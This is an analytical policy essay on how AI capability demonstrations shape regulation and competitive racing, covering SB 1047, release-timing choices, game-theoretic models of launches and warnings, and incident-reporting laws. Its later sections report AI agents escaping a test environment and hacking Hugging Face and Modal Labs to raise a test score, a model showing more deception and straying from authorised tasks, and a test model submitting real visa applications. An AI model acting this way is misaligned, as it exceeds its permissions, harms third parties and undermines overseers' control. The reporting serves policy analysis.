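Conditions in the model favor a pause more than real conditions would. Pausing removes the risk completely, yet each paused state keeps its chance of the prize. The states move once, and each can count on what the other does. Roussel and colleagues accept that an agreement could still fail for lack of ways to verify it. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. Their evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control includes Biden's executive order, which Trump had revoked more than a year before the paper came out. In response to the Future of Life Institute's campaign, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, points to Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a route to superintelligence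 backed by more than $53 billion soon after the campaign's statement. Under the model, the United States should not expect a pause if China's government sets a low *C*.

### California's veto

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and made them liable if they failed to do so and their technology later caused serious damage. California's legislature passed it on 28 August 2024. Three weeks later, Governor Gavin Newsom told a conference, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," and expressed concern about the state's competitiveness (*Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill*, Bloomberg, 2024). He also said he felt a deep responsibility to address the extreme risks (*Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills*, Los Angeles Times, 2024).

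Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His main objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) was that it selected models by their cost and computing power, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also mentioned that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California and warned against curtailing innovation. But he named no rival or model release, although OpenAI had introduced o1 that month.

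Competition probably mattered more to him than the message suggests, given what he had said on stage. He feared competition for companies and jobs, which had little to do with what any particular model could do. He still signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills that month.

### Washington after January 2025

Trump promised to cancel Biden's executive order at a rally in Iowa in December 2023 (The Washington Times, 2024). The Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the pledge, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Critics were already saying that the order could end US dominance over China (Washington Examiner, 2024). Trump had therefore decided to cancel the order more than a year before DeepSeek published R1, the model that Sacks cited to defend the decision. Trump's replacement order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial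 Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), made "global AI dominance" official policy, again without naming a rival or a model. It also required officials to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy.

In February 2025 Vance opened his speech at the Paris summit, a successor to Britain's safety summit at Bletchley Park, by saying he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety (Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025)). He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry and said the US intended to remain the leader. More than 60 countries signed the summit's joint statement, but the US did not (Associated Press, 2025). The free-market R Street Institute welcomed the speech as a break with the gloom of earlier summits (R Street Institute's *Vice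 President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*). Three weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Vance also warned other governments against partnering with authoritarian regimes, but he did not name the company.

The White House titled its July 2025 plan "Winning the Race". Its opening lines compare AI to the space race, according to Asia Times. The plan called for removing barriers to innovation and cutting red tape. R1, which was already out, made it easier to win support for the plan. The plan probably would not have been much stricter without R1, because the same officials had been promising lighter rules since before the election.

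### Overriding state laws

Congress had passed no general AI law, and companies faced a growing number of state laws. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that state rules could weaken the economy and undermine national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Two months later the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters' main argument was competition with China. One lobbyist said, "We're in a race with China," and blamed a "fractured, state-by-state system" for slowing American companies.

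The Senate removed the ban from the bill in July by 99 votes to 1. Many senators accepted that competition with China mattered, but it evidently did not persuade them to cancel their own states' laws without a replacement. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, had warned that a country that falls behind China in AI will "fall behind everywhere". In December 2025 Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal those laws, but it can discourage legislatures from passing new ones.

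### Europe's delay

The European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028. Competition was part of the background. In April 2025 the European Commission said it wanted Europe to become a global leader in AI, and it asked businesses how to lighten the Act's burden, especially on small companies. But the reason it gave for the delay itself was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late.

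That reason is credible, and it would justify a delay even if Europe had no rivals. It also doesn't depend on any particular release, unlike the French, German and Italian objections of November 2023, which aimed to protect companies competing with ChatGPT's maker. Brussels was also under pressure from Washington, since Vance had said in Paris that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening the screws on its technology companies. Outsiders can't tell how much each of these mattered, but of the cases here, the delay is the hardest to blame on a demonstration of AI capability.

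### When rivals talk

Rivalry can also lead governments to negotiate. At a summit in Washington on 25 September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI. Each government's written version of the agreement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), commits the two countries to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next exchange by November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American text uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese text uses "AI".

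Neither text limits what anyone may build or requires testing. Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that the US trade representative said the meeting had produced "no specific new AI developments", and that Trump said he would leave regulation of advanced AI unchanged. Xi publicly called for AI to stay under human control. This fits Abiri's view that a race mentality leaves governments willing to talk but unwilling to accept limits that might bind them more than the other side.

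The incident channel could still help by letting one government tell the other that a frightening event was an accident before the other responds to it as an attack. But neither could use it to find out whether the other was secretly racing, and a pause in Roussel and colleagues' model would require that knowledge. Neither text mentions a release. The announcement followed weeks of calls for stricter rules from prominent people in technology and politics, and Mythos had already worried officials in Beijing, so demonstrations of capability probably helped bring about the talks.

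## When to release: early, late or in stages

Trump and Xi agreed to talk about AI but did not limit what anyone may build, so developers still mostly decide when the public sees a new model. A developer that expects a demonstration to bring both regulation and racing can try to time it to get more regulation and less racing. OpenAI has long argued for releasing early and often, while Anthropic kept a working chatbot private in 2022.

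### The case for releasing early

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* bases its case for iterative deployment on the company's view of how AI progresses. OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive in one sudden leap. In that case, today's models would teach little about AGI, and it would be sensible to treat them with more caution than they seem to need. The company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. If that is right, developers can learn from each release how people misuse a model and where its safeguards fail, and apply those lessons to the next one.

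Releases also give people outside the company time to prepare. A school, for example, can rewrite its exams for a chatbot only after someone has seen it. Altman wrote in *Our principles* (April 2026) that society has to contend with each level of capability, understand it and integrate it.

AI progress may not be steady. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thinks there have already been several abrupt changes and expects more. He also thinks many trends in how AI systems behave would reverse once the systems were capable enough. If so, people could draw the wrong lessons from one release when preparing the next.

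For early release to help, the preparation time it adds must also outweigh the time lost to faster development. Suppose an AI able to run cyberattacks unaided would arrive in year eight if developers kept their models private, and the public would hear of it a year before. If developers instead released every step, competition would bring the date forward to year six, but people would start preparing in year one and have five years instead of one. The extra time helps with passing laws and repairing software, which people rarely do before they see a need. But research on controlling AI that would have gone ahead anyway loses two years, so early release is worse if that research is the main shortage.

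### The case for holding back

Each release shows rivals that something works and that people want it. A developer can limit how much rivals learn by choosing whether to not build the model, build it in complete secrecy, build it and let word get out, show it in demonstrations, or release it to everyone. Each option gives rivals more reason to hurry than the one before.

This works only if secrecy holds, and engineers talk and change jobs. How much a leak gives away depends on the method. If there was one obvious approach, the news that it succeeded may be nearly all a competitor needs. If success took a clever trick, competitors will start looking for it after a leak but still won't know what it is.

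Waiting also achieves little if another company is about to release something similar. A developer that withholds its models while training better ones widens the gap between what it has and what the public knows. When it finally releases, officials face a bigger jump in capability, with rules they wrote for older systems. Holding back is safest when the developer also slows its own development, or when its silence keeps others from speeding up.

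### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user typed. It published a small version and withheld the full one, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce spam and false news. In this staged release, OpenAI watched for harm as it put out larger versions in May and August, then published the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

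The stages did not keep the capability scarce. In August two young computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of the full-size model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Altman now calls the original worry misplaced but credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. He is probably right about GPT-2, since anyone has been able to download the full model since 2019 without any disaster. That is little evidence of whether stages would help with a dangerous model, but the copy suggests that they would delay others by months at most, unless the model was much harder to build.

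GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. OpenAI published a paper on it in May 2020 and gave selected developers access through an API that summer. Their demonstrations spread widely on social media, and in July Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the hype was "way too much". DeepMind trained a larger language model, Gopher, in the last two months of 2020 but did not announce it until December 2021. By the end of May 2021, companies in China and South Korea had announced models of about GPT-3's size, and a year later Meta offered researchers the weights of a model that size.

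Ben Cottier, who studied how models like GPT-3 spread, counts publicity and incremental research, in which developers extend each other's published work, among the main drivers. Their effects are hard to separate for GPT-3, because OpenAI published its methods and results together and some other companies were already building large language models. DeepMind caught up by building Gopher within seven months of the GPT-3 paper, which suggests that openness helps competitors. But because DeepMind kept quiet about Gopher, the public and governments did not know for a year how many companies could build such models.

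### Anthropic and the chatbot it kept back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT, and used it for safety research instead of offering it to the public. It released Claude in March 2023, when the model was no longer far ahead of what people could use.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, praised Anthropic's decision in an October 2023 report. It argued that the company had shown it was willing to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. Helen Toner, one of the report's three writers, sat on OpenAI's board at the time. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* explains that the report is about costly signals, which are promises or actions that are believable because whoever makes them would lose something by backing out. Anthropic's caution was credible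 because the company gave up customers, investment and fame.

But Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back could not reassure competitors at the time, because hardly anyone outside the industry knew in 2022 that Claude existed. To announce its restraint, Anthropic would have had to reveal what it was holding back. CSET seems aware of this difficulty, since it also treats the choice as one of how to reveal a capability and through which channels.

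Critics of the praise doubt that Claude stayed secret. They say OpenAI employees had heard about it or seen it demonstrated, and that this may have encouraged OpenAI to build ChatGPT. Nobody has produced evidence that it did, and the people who suggested it offered it as a guess. OpenAI's own staff give a different account, describing ChatGPT as a modest project that few of them were excited about.

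Even if the rumour is true, Anthropic's restraint made some difference. A leak to a few engineers does not draw investors to a whole industry or lead Google to declare a "code red". OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT did both. Anthropic could not make its own restraint last once a competitor had acted. The delay kept Claude from starting the rush, but it started anyway, about half a year after Anthropic had a model that could have set it off.

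### The GPT-4 forecasts

Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI asked forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions how changes in timing, publicity and commercial terms would affect measurable signs of "acceleration risk". OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* uses this term for the danger that a release lowers safety standards through racing, spreads bad norms and brings advanced AI sooner. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the risk, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's.

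OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a livestreamed demonstration and a list of exam results, and opened it to paying ChatGPT subscribers the same day. It kept the model's size and training methods secret, citing competition and safety, so rivals learned what the model could do but not how OpenAI had built it.

According to the card, OpenAI had already spent six months on safety research and testing, partly because of acceleration risk. The card gives no reason for not waiting longer. It cites recent deployments as evidence that quiet communication has limits, especially when a capability is new and easy to use.

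This very likely refers to ChatGPT. The public took little notice of nearly the same models when only developers could use them, and the modest tone of the announcement hardly mattered once anyone could try the chatbot for free. A company that wants a quiet launch therefore has to limit access, for instance with a waiting list or a high price, rather than just skip the press release.

The forecasts are weak evidence of how much a delay would have achieved. OpenAI published the direction of the predicted effects but not their size, and nobody can check the forecasts because OpenAI did not hold GPT-4 back until September 2023. By March, Google had reassigned its staff, and it opened Bard to the public a week after GPT-4 came out. A delay would also have put off some of the regulatory response, since the public letter calling for a pause in training and President Biden's executive order both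 came after GPT-4.

The GPT-4 system card also predicted that the model would affect international stability mainly by raising demand for competing products in other countries. Baidu's Ernie Bot doesn't support this prediction, because Baidu announced it before GPT-4 came out.

### Why a firm that would rather wait may launch

Choi and colleagues show how two firms can both launch early even though both would earn more if they both waited. In their model, a firm can deploy its system in the first of two periods, or test it privately and deploy in the second. The system may be unsafe, and if it causes a catastrophe, the firm pays for only part of the damage. An early launch reveals whether the system is safe and wins a larger share of the later market.

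Two firms can each gain by launching early even though both would do better if both waited. Suppose, using invented numbers, that launching early costs a firm 5 on average, because the system may prove dangerous, and that the later market is worth 60. Firms that launch at the same time split the market equally. If only one launches early, it gets 48 and the other gets 12.

| Your choice | Your payoff if the rival waits | Your payoff if the rival launches early |
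|---|---|---|
| Wait | 30 | 12 |
| Launch early | 43 | 25 |

Each firm does better by launching early, whatever its rival does, so both launch early and get 25 instead of the 30 they would get if both waited. This result depends on the size of the first-mover advantage. If the early firm got only 33 of the 60, launching early against a rival that waits would bring 28, and both firms would wait.

The example assumes that private testing works perfectly, so an early launch teaches nobody anything. When tests are poor and the firms' systems are alike, too few firms may launch because each is tempted to wait and learn from a rival's launch. OpenAI's argument for learning from real use is therefore strongest where laboratory tests are worst. The argument also depends on being able to undo a launch. Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system without further harm, which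 is true of a chatbot but not of published weights.

In some versions of the game, each firm launches early only because it expects the other to. The paper calls this a race driven by fear of missing out. A credible promise to wait could stop this race, but it would not help in the example above, where a firm does better by launching early even if its rival waits.

The paper suggests starting with liability. A single firm's interest in waiting matches society's when

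(total harm − firm's liability) / firm's liability = consumers' benefit / firm's profit.

If a safe system brings its maker a profit of 10 and consumers a benefit of 30, and a catastrophe does 400 of harm, the right liability for the firm is 100, because it then gets a quarter of the gains and pays a quarter of the harm. Competition still pushes the firm to launch early, and governments have few ways to shrink a first-mover advantage. The paper therefore accepts that direct rules on risky systems, such as the EU's AI Act, may be necessary.

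### Waiting only while ahead

In early 2026 Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that could pose a catastrophic risk. Under the new wording, quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, the company will delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

The race models support the reasoning, since a wide lead lets a developer be more cautious. But under the clause, a competitor can end Anthropic's obligation to wait by demonstrating a model as strong as Anthropic's best, even though Anthropic's own model is no less dangerous than before. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has a lead, and developers have often misjudged how close their competitors were.

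Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that AI companies had created the race by stalling regulation for years. He argued that the pressure might not have grown so strong if they had pushed to make their voluntary promises law. This criticism is a little unfair to Anthropic, which has asked for binding rules, though its own draft bill was weaker than the one before Congress.

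On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei said Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Both delays are short compared with the six months that the GPT-4 forecasters considered, but they slow the building of models as well as their release, which avoids the problem of a growing hidden gap.

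### OpenAI slows down

OpenAI changed its mind after an accident. On 21 July 2026 the company revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a security test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman paused training and later said the industry might have to pace development so that society could "harden". A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

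In August OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that new safeguards were guiding the pace of its work, and that there were early signs a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's highest category of hacking risk. By September Altman was discussing a voluntary pause with rival companies, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought agreement would be difficult. That month OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models after another agent escaped.

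Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had then dropped its plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. This is a clear case of a developer holding back a finished model amid fierce competition, though the pause was short, since OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

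These steps all began with a break-in that had named victims and that OpenAI's staff saw from the inside, rather than with an impressive launch. That fits the earlier finding that harm moves people more reliably than capability does, which seems to apply to developers as well as legislators.

### Limits that everyone keeps

A company that slows down alone puts itself at a disadvantage, and OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's launch, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* bases the limits on the belief that AI should give people more power over their lives, which it also gives as the company's reason for building AI. Each limit could loosen as safety methods improve,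 and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing it.

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever thought that stopping superintelligence would take something like global surveillance, and that even this might not work. They also suggested that developers could agree to limit how much capability grows each year, and the new proposal develops that idea.

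OpenAI has suggested setting a limit by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Better models score lower, and a model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. The limit would be a score that nobody may go below for the time being. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own scores. He admitted that they show competitors where OpenAI stands, but judged shared safety measures to be more urgent.

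Publishing the scores revealed a competitive position, which can intensify a close race. So far, the response has been a similar disclosure from Anthropic, whose chief science officer published the company's figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan considers perplexity an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. It captures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and leaves out the reinforcement learning that later teaches the model to solve problems and write code.

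GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but had nearly the same perplexity scores, according to OpenAI figures reported in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Reasoning models appeared in those years, so a limit based on perplexity would have missed most of the progress. Scores have since improved sharply, and OpenAI's next internal model is further ahead again. Mowshowitz also points out that scores from different model families are hard to compare, which matters if several companies are to keep to one limit.

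The proposal has bigger problems than its yardstick. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that it does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to one that did not. Without checks, each company would have to trust its rivals not to cross the limit in private, because outsiders cannot see a model that is withheld. The limits would also not apply to a developer that never signed, such as Moonshot.

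The table sets the options side by side.

| Option | Effect on rules | Effect on racing | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release each model early (ChatGPT) | Gives officials something to act on | Can set off a rush by rivals and investors | Fairly strong on both counts, but mostly from one launch |
| Open one model in stages (GPT-2) | No rule followed | Outsiders copied the model before the last stage | Weak, because the model proved fairly harmless |
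| Keep a finished model private (Claude, 2022) | Officials learn nothing | Avoids starting a rush, until a rival releases | Weak, and partly dependent on rumour |
| Wait longer and launch quietly (advice on GPT-4) | Probably postpones them too | Forecasters expected less acceleration | Weak, since OpenAI did not try it |
| Delay only while ahead (Anthropic, 2026) | None directly | Caution can end when a rival catches up | Supported by race models, with no public test yet |
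| Agree on shared limits (Altman and Brockman, 2026) | Could supply a text for a later law | Lowers the reward for going first, if somebody checks | Theory only, since no limit exists |

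## Whom to tell first: the public, governments or defenders

A developer that holds a model back still has to decide what to say about it. If its tests reveal a danger that somebody could fix, silence leaves everyone exposed, but a public warning also reaches competitors. The developer could instead report the danger confidentially to a government or to the people who can fix it. Ding works out when each option makes an accident less likely.

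### A warning with two audiences

The model has two labs. The first knows how advanced its own research is, and its tests may turn up verifiable evidence of a danger. If they do, the lab can publish a warning or stay silent. Publishing takes work, because the lab has to check the evidence and remove details that attackers could use.

When a lab warns defenders, they respond by patching software or tightening filters, which lowers the chance of an accident that would hurt both the lab and its rival. The rival decides whether to bring forward its next big research investment. The warning leaves out the first lab's progress, but the rival can guess at it because advanced projects produce alarming findings more often.

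The confirmed danger makes hurrying look riskier to the rival. The hint of progress makes it look more valuable, because there may be a market or a contract that the rival can still win if it moves soon. The rival hurries if it puts the chance that the first lab is advanced at *u* or more, where

*u* = (loss from hurrying + extra risk from the confirmed danger − gain if the first lab is ordinary) / (additional gain if it is advanced).

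Let *q* be the share of advanced labs among all labs that have found a danger. Public warnings make the rival hurry at least some of the time if *q* is greater than *u*, and never otherwise.

In Ding's numerical example, one lab in five finds a danger. Of those labs, 70% are advanced, compared with 10% of the labs that find nothing. By hurrying, the rival gains 10 if the first lab is advanced and 0 if it is ordinary. Either way, the rival loses 3, plus another 3 if the danger is real. So *u* is (3 + 3 − 0)/10, or 0.6. With no news, the rival expects to lose 1.4 by hurrying, so it keeps to its schedule. If it heard that a randomly chosen lab had found a danger, it would expect to gain 7 − 6 = 1 by hurrying.

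However, an advanced lab loses 3 if a rival speeds up, because it has a lead to protect, while an ordinary lab loses only 1. Advanced labs therefore stay silent more often on the same evidence. The rival knows this, so it infers less progress from a warning than it otherwise would.

Suppose that warning the public is worth 4 to the lab, counting both its benefit from the repairs and any outside reward, and that the cost of a warning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. If the rival always hurried after a warning, advanced labs would warn only when the cost was below 1, and ordinary labs when it was below 3. Only 44% of warnings would then come from advanced labs, too few to make hurrying worthwhile. If the rival never hurried, 70% of warnings would come from advanced labs, enough to make hurrying worthwhile. In equilibrium, the rival hurries after 60.6% of warnings, and exactly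 60% of warnings come from advanced labs, the share at which the rival does equally well whether or not it hurries.

At that rate, an ordinary lab with a cost of 3 warns, because its limit is 4 − 0.606 × 1, or about 3.4. An advanced lab with the same cost and evidence does not, because its limit is 4 − 0.606 × 3, or about 2.2.

Each warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points through repairs, but a rival that hurries raises it by 4. On average, a warning lowers the risk by 3 − 0.606 × 4, or about 0.58 points. Only 4.24% of labs issue a warning, so the overall risk falls by about 0.024 points.

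If the return to warning rises to 7, perhaps because a government pays for reports, more labs of both kinds give warnings. Hurrying is then always the better choice, and every warning adds 4 − 3 = 1 point of risk, so the public would be safer with no warnings.

Ding then goes back to the return of 4 and adds a confidential channel that the rival cannot see. A confidential report reaches fewer defenders, so it lowers the risk by 2 points instead of 3 and is worth 3.75 to the lab. An advanced lab gains an extra 0.25 by going public but loses 3 if the rival hurries, so the two options are equally good when the rival hurries after 0.25/3, or 8.3%, of public warnings. If the rival hurried more often, every advanced lab would report confidentially, and public warnings would no longer be a sign of progress. If it hurried less often, every advanced lab would go public, and the rival would always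 gain by hurrying.

| | Public warnings only, return of 4 | Public warnings only, return of 7 | Public (4) and confidential (3.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced labs that report a danger they found | 18.2% | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| Ordinary labs that report a danger they found | 28.3% | 50.0% | 32.6% |
| Public warnings that make the rival hurry | 60.6% | 100% | 8.3% |
| Share of public warnings from advanced labs | 60.0% | 60.9% | 60.0% |
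| Change in accident risk, percentage points | −0.024 | +0.077 | −0.159 |

About a third of the advanced labs that report use the confidential channel, which is enough to make risk fall more than six times as much. Advanced labs still issue 60% of the published warnings, so an auditor who read only those would miss the improvement.

### What would break the result

The most reassuring result in the model is that voluntary warnings always lower the risk when the lab's only reward is the repairs. Such a lab pays for the warning and suffers from any accident, so it warns only if the repairs outweigh the danger from a hurrying rival. If the lab also gets publicity or a subsidy, a lower risk is no longer guaranteed. In the example, repairs account for only 0.75 of the return of 4.

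The guarantee does not cover Anthropic's Mythos announcement because the company stood to gain from the publicity. Anthropic also published test scores, whereas a warning in the theoretical model reveals only the danger. OpenAI could therefore read how well Mythos performed instead of having to guess.

The result also depends on the confidential channel staying confidential. If the rival learns of the reports, they provoke it as public warnings do but reach fewer defenders. Labs must also have reason to use the channel, and with these numbers none would if a confidential report were worth about 1.8 less to the lab than a public one. Finally, the rival must have a chance of catching up. If the lead is too wide, news of progress discourages the rival, so an advanced lab has a reason to advertise it.

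Ding shows that the main pattern holds under some changes. A higher reward still leads to more warnings and more rushing when some rivals find it harder to speed up than others.

In the model, a law forcing every lab to report would raise the overall risk by 0.2 points if the reports were public, because the rival would know that 70% of them came from advanced labs and would always hurry. If the reports were confidential, the rival would learn nothing and the risk would fall by 0.4 points, which is better than any of the voluntary arrangements in the table. This assumes that labs obey and keep looking for dangers that they would then have to report.

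The model has no legislature, so a public warning can prompt repairs or provoke a competitor but can never lead to regulation. The model therefore understates the drawbacks of secrecy.

### Reporting to Washington

In 2024 Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a confidential channel for reporting dangerous AI capabilities. A coordinator in the US government would receive evidence from developers and other testers and pass the important reports to the agencies and companies able to respond, to give defenders as much time as possible. The idea comes from computer security, where researchers usually tell a software maker about a flaw before they make it public.

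The US government has since built parts of such a system. Developers can give it up to 30 days' early access to a powerful model, and the Treasury has a clearinghouse for software flaws. The newest part, a duty to report incidents, came out of an accident. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's real website. Nobody processed them. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form and found the live one when the practice form failed to load.

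Anthropic published its own account a day later without naming the systems affected. The same day, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm. Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026) reports that the task force called this a national security obligation but specified no penalties. The demand is not a binding rule until somebody can enforce it. Semafor's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026) described it as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

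The task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design the reporting system. The Next Web's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that the system should give officials early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). On 16 October three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on the narrower problem of AI agents crossing boundaries that nobody told them to cross. The agencies also asked for reports of near-misses.

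Hoefer points out that the most useful reports are the most dangerous ones for a company to write. An honest account sets out what failed and when the engineers knew, which is what a prosecutor or a plaintiff's lawyer wants to know. Emergent, which sells app-building software, reports in *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* that the task force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. That is narrower than the general protection that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out in September, when he said the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI labs (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

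In Ding's terms, lighter liability is an outside reward for reporting. If it applied only to public disclosures, it could increase both warnings and racing. Protecting both channels equally avoids most of the extra racing, because it leaves the gap between them unchanged, and that gap determines how often the rival speeds up.

Another legal protection, the US law on sharing information about cyberattacks, was due to expire in December 2026, while the Trump AI task force was discussing how to get critical industries to report attacks that use AI (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*).

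### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois require some of this by law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report such incidents and sets a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to the trade news site The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

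If Ding is correct, the laws direct the two kinds of information to roughly the right audiences. A published framework describes a company's procedures and reveals little to rivals about the company's latest results. In California, incident reports go to officials and are exempt from public records requests.

None of the three laws can be traced to one impressive release. SB 53 grew out of Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in September 2024. He asked a group of academics for advice at the time, and their June 2025 report recommended more transparency and a system for reporting incidents. Scott Wiener, the senator behind SB 1047, put much of this into SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

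Illinois could draw on the California and New York laws. Its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, three months after the Mythos announcement, and the announcement may have helped it pass. But the main duties were older than Mythos, and SB 1047 would already have required audits. In California and New York, at least, the laws came from people who kept working on a proposal after press attention had faded, as Kingdon's account of policy entrepreneurs would predict. ChatGPT had put the subject on their agenda, but the first of the laws came almost three years after its launch, and only after an earlier bill had been vetoed.

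AI incident-reporting laws have already shown a weakness. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, California officials said the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting under SB 53, which depends mostly on deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public has learned of such incidents only from independent researchers, government testers, the companies whose agents misbehaved and the companies they attacked. Since several jurisdictions already had reporting rules, GovAI takes this as a sign of gaps in them.

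Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that New York's approach covers too few systems. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download and run could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Someone who released such a worm would be unlikely to report it. Matias and Zhang want independent reporting that extends beyond the largest developers.

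A developer can also discover a dangerous capability before any incident occurs, as Anthropic did when it tested Mythos Preview. The closest thing to a duty to reveal such a finding is a clause in SB 53 that requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally.

### Mythos 5.1 and the British testers

Britain's AI Security Institute depends on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). In September 2026 the institute learned how far it could rely on that goodwill.

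Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that the company had declined to submit it to the British institute for testing before release, although similar American organisations had access. At first, this appeared to be Anthropic's own choice. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the institute had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model.

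Politico reported a different explanation on 24 September. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The official added that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

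That last claim is hard to reconcile with the institute's own evaluation of Mythos Preview, which it published in the spring, within weeks of the announcement. Anthropic did not comment. When it released the model, it had said it was coordinating with the US government to give foreign partners access quickly. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request also affected Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models, all launched on 22 September.

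The White House reversed itself within weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give the institute early access. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) interpreted this as a softer line on international safety work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days from the first report of the request until access was restored.

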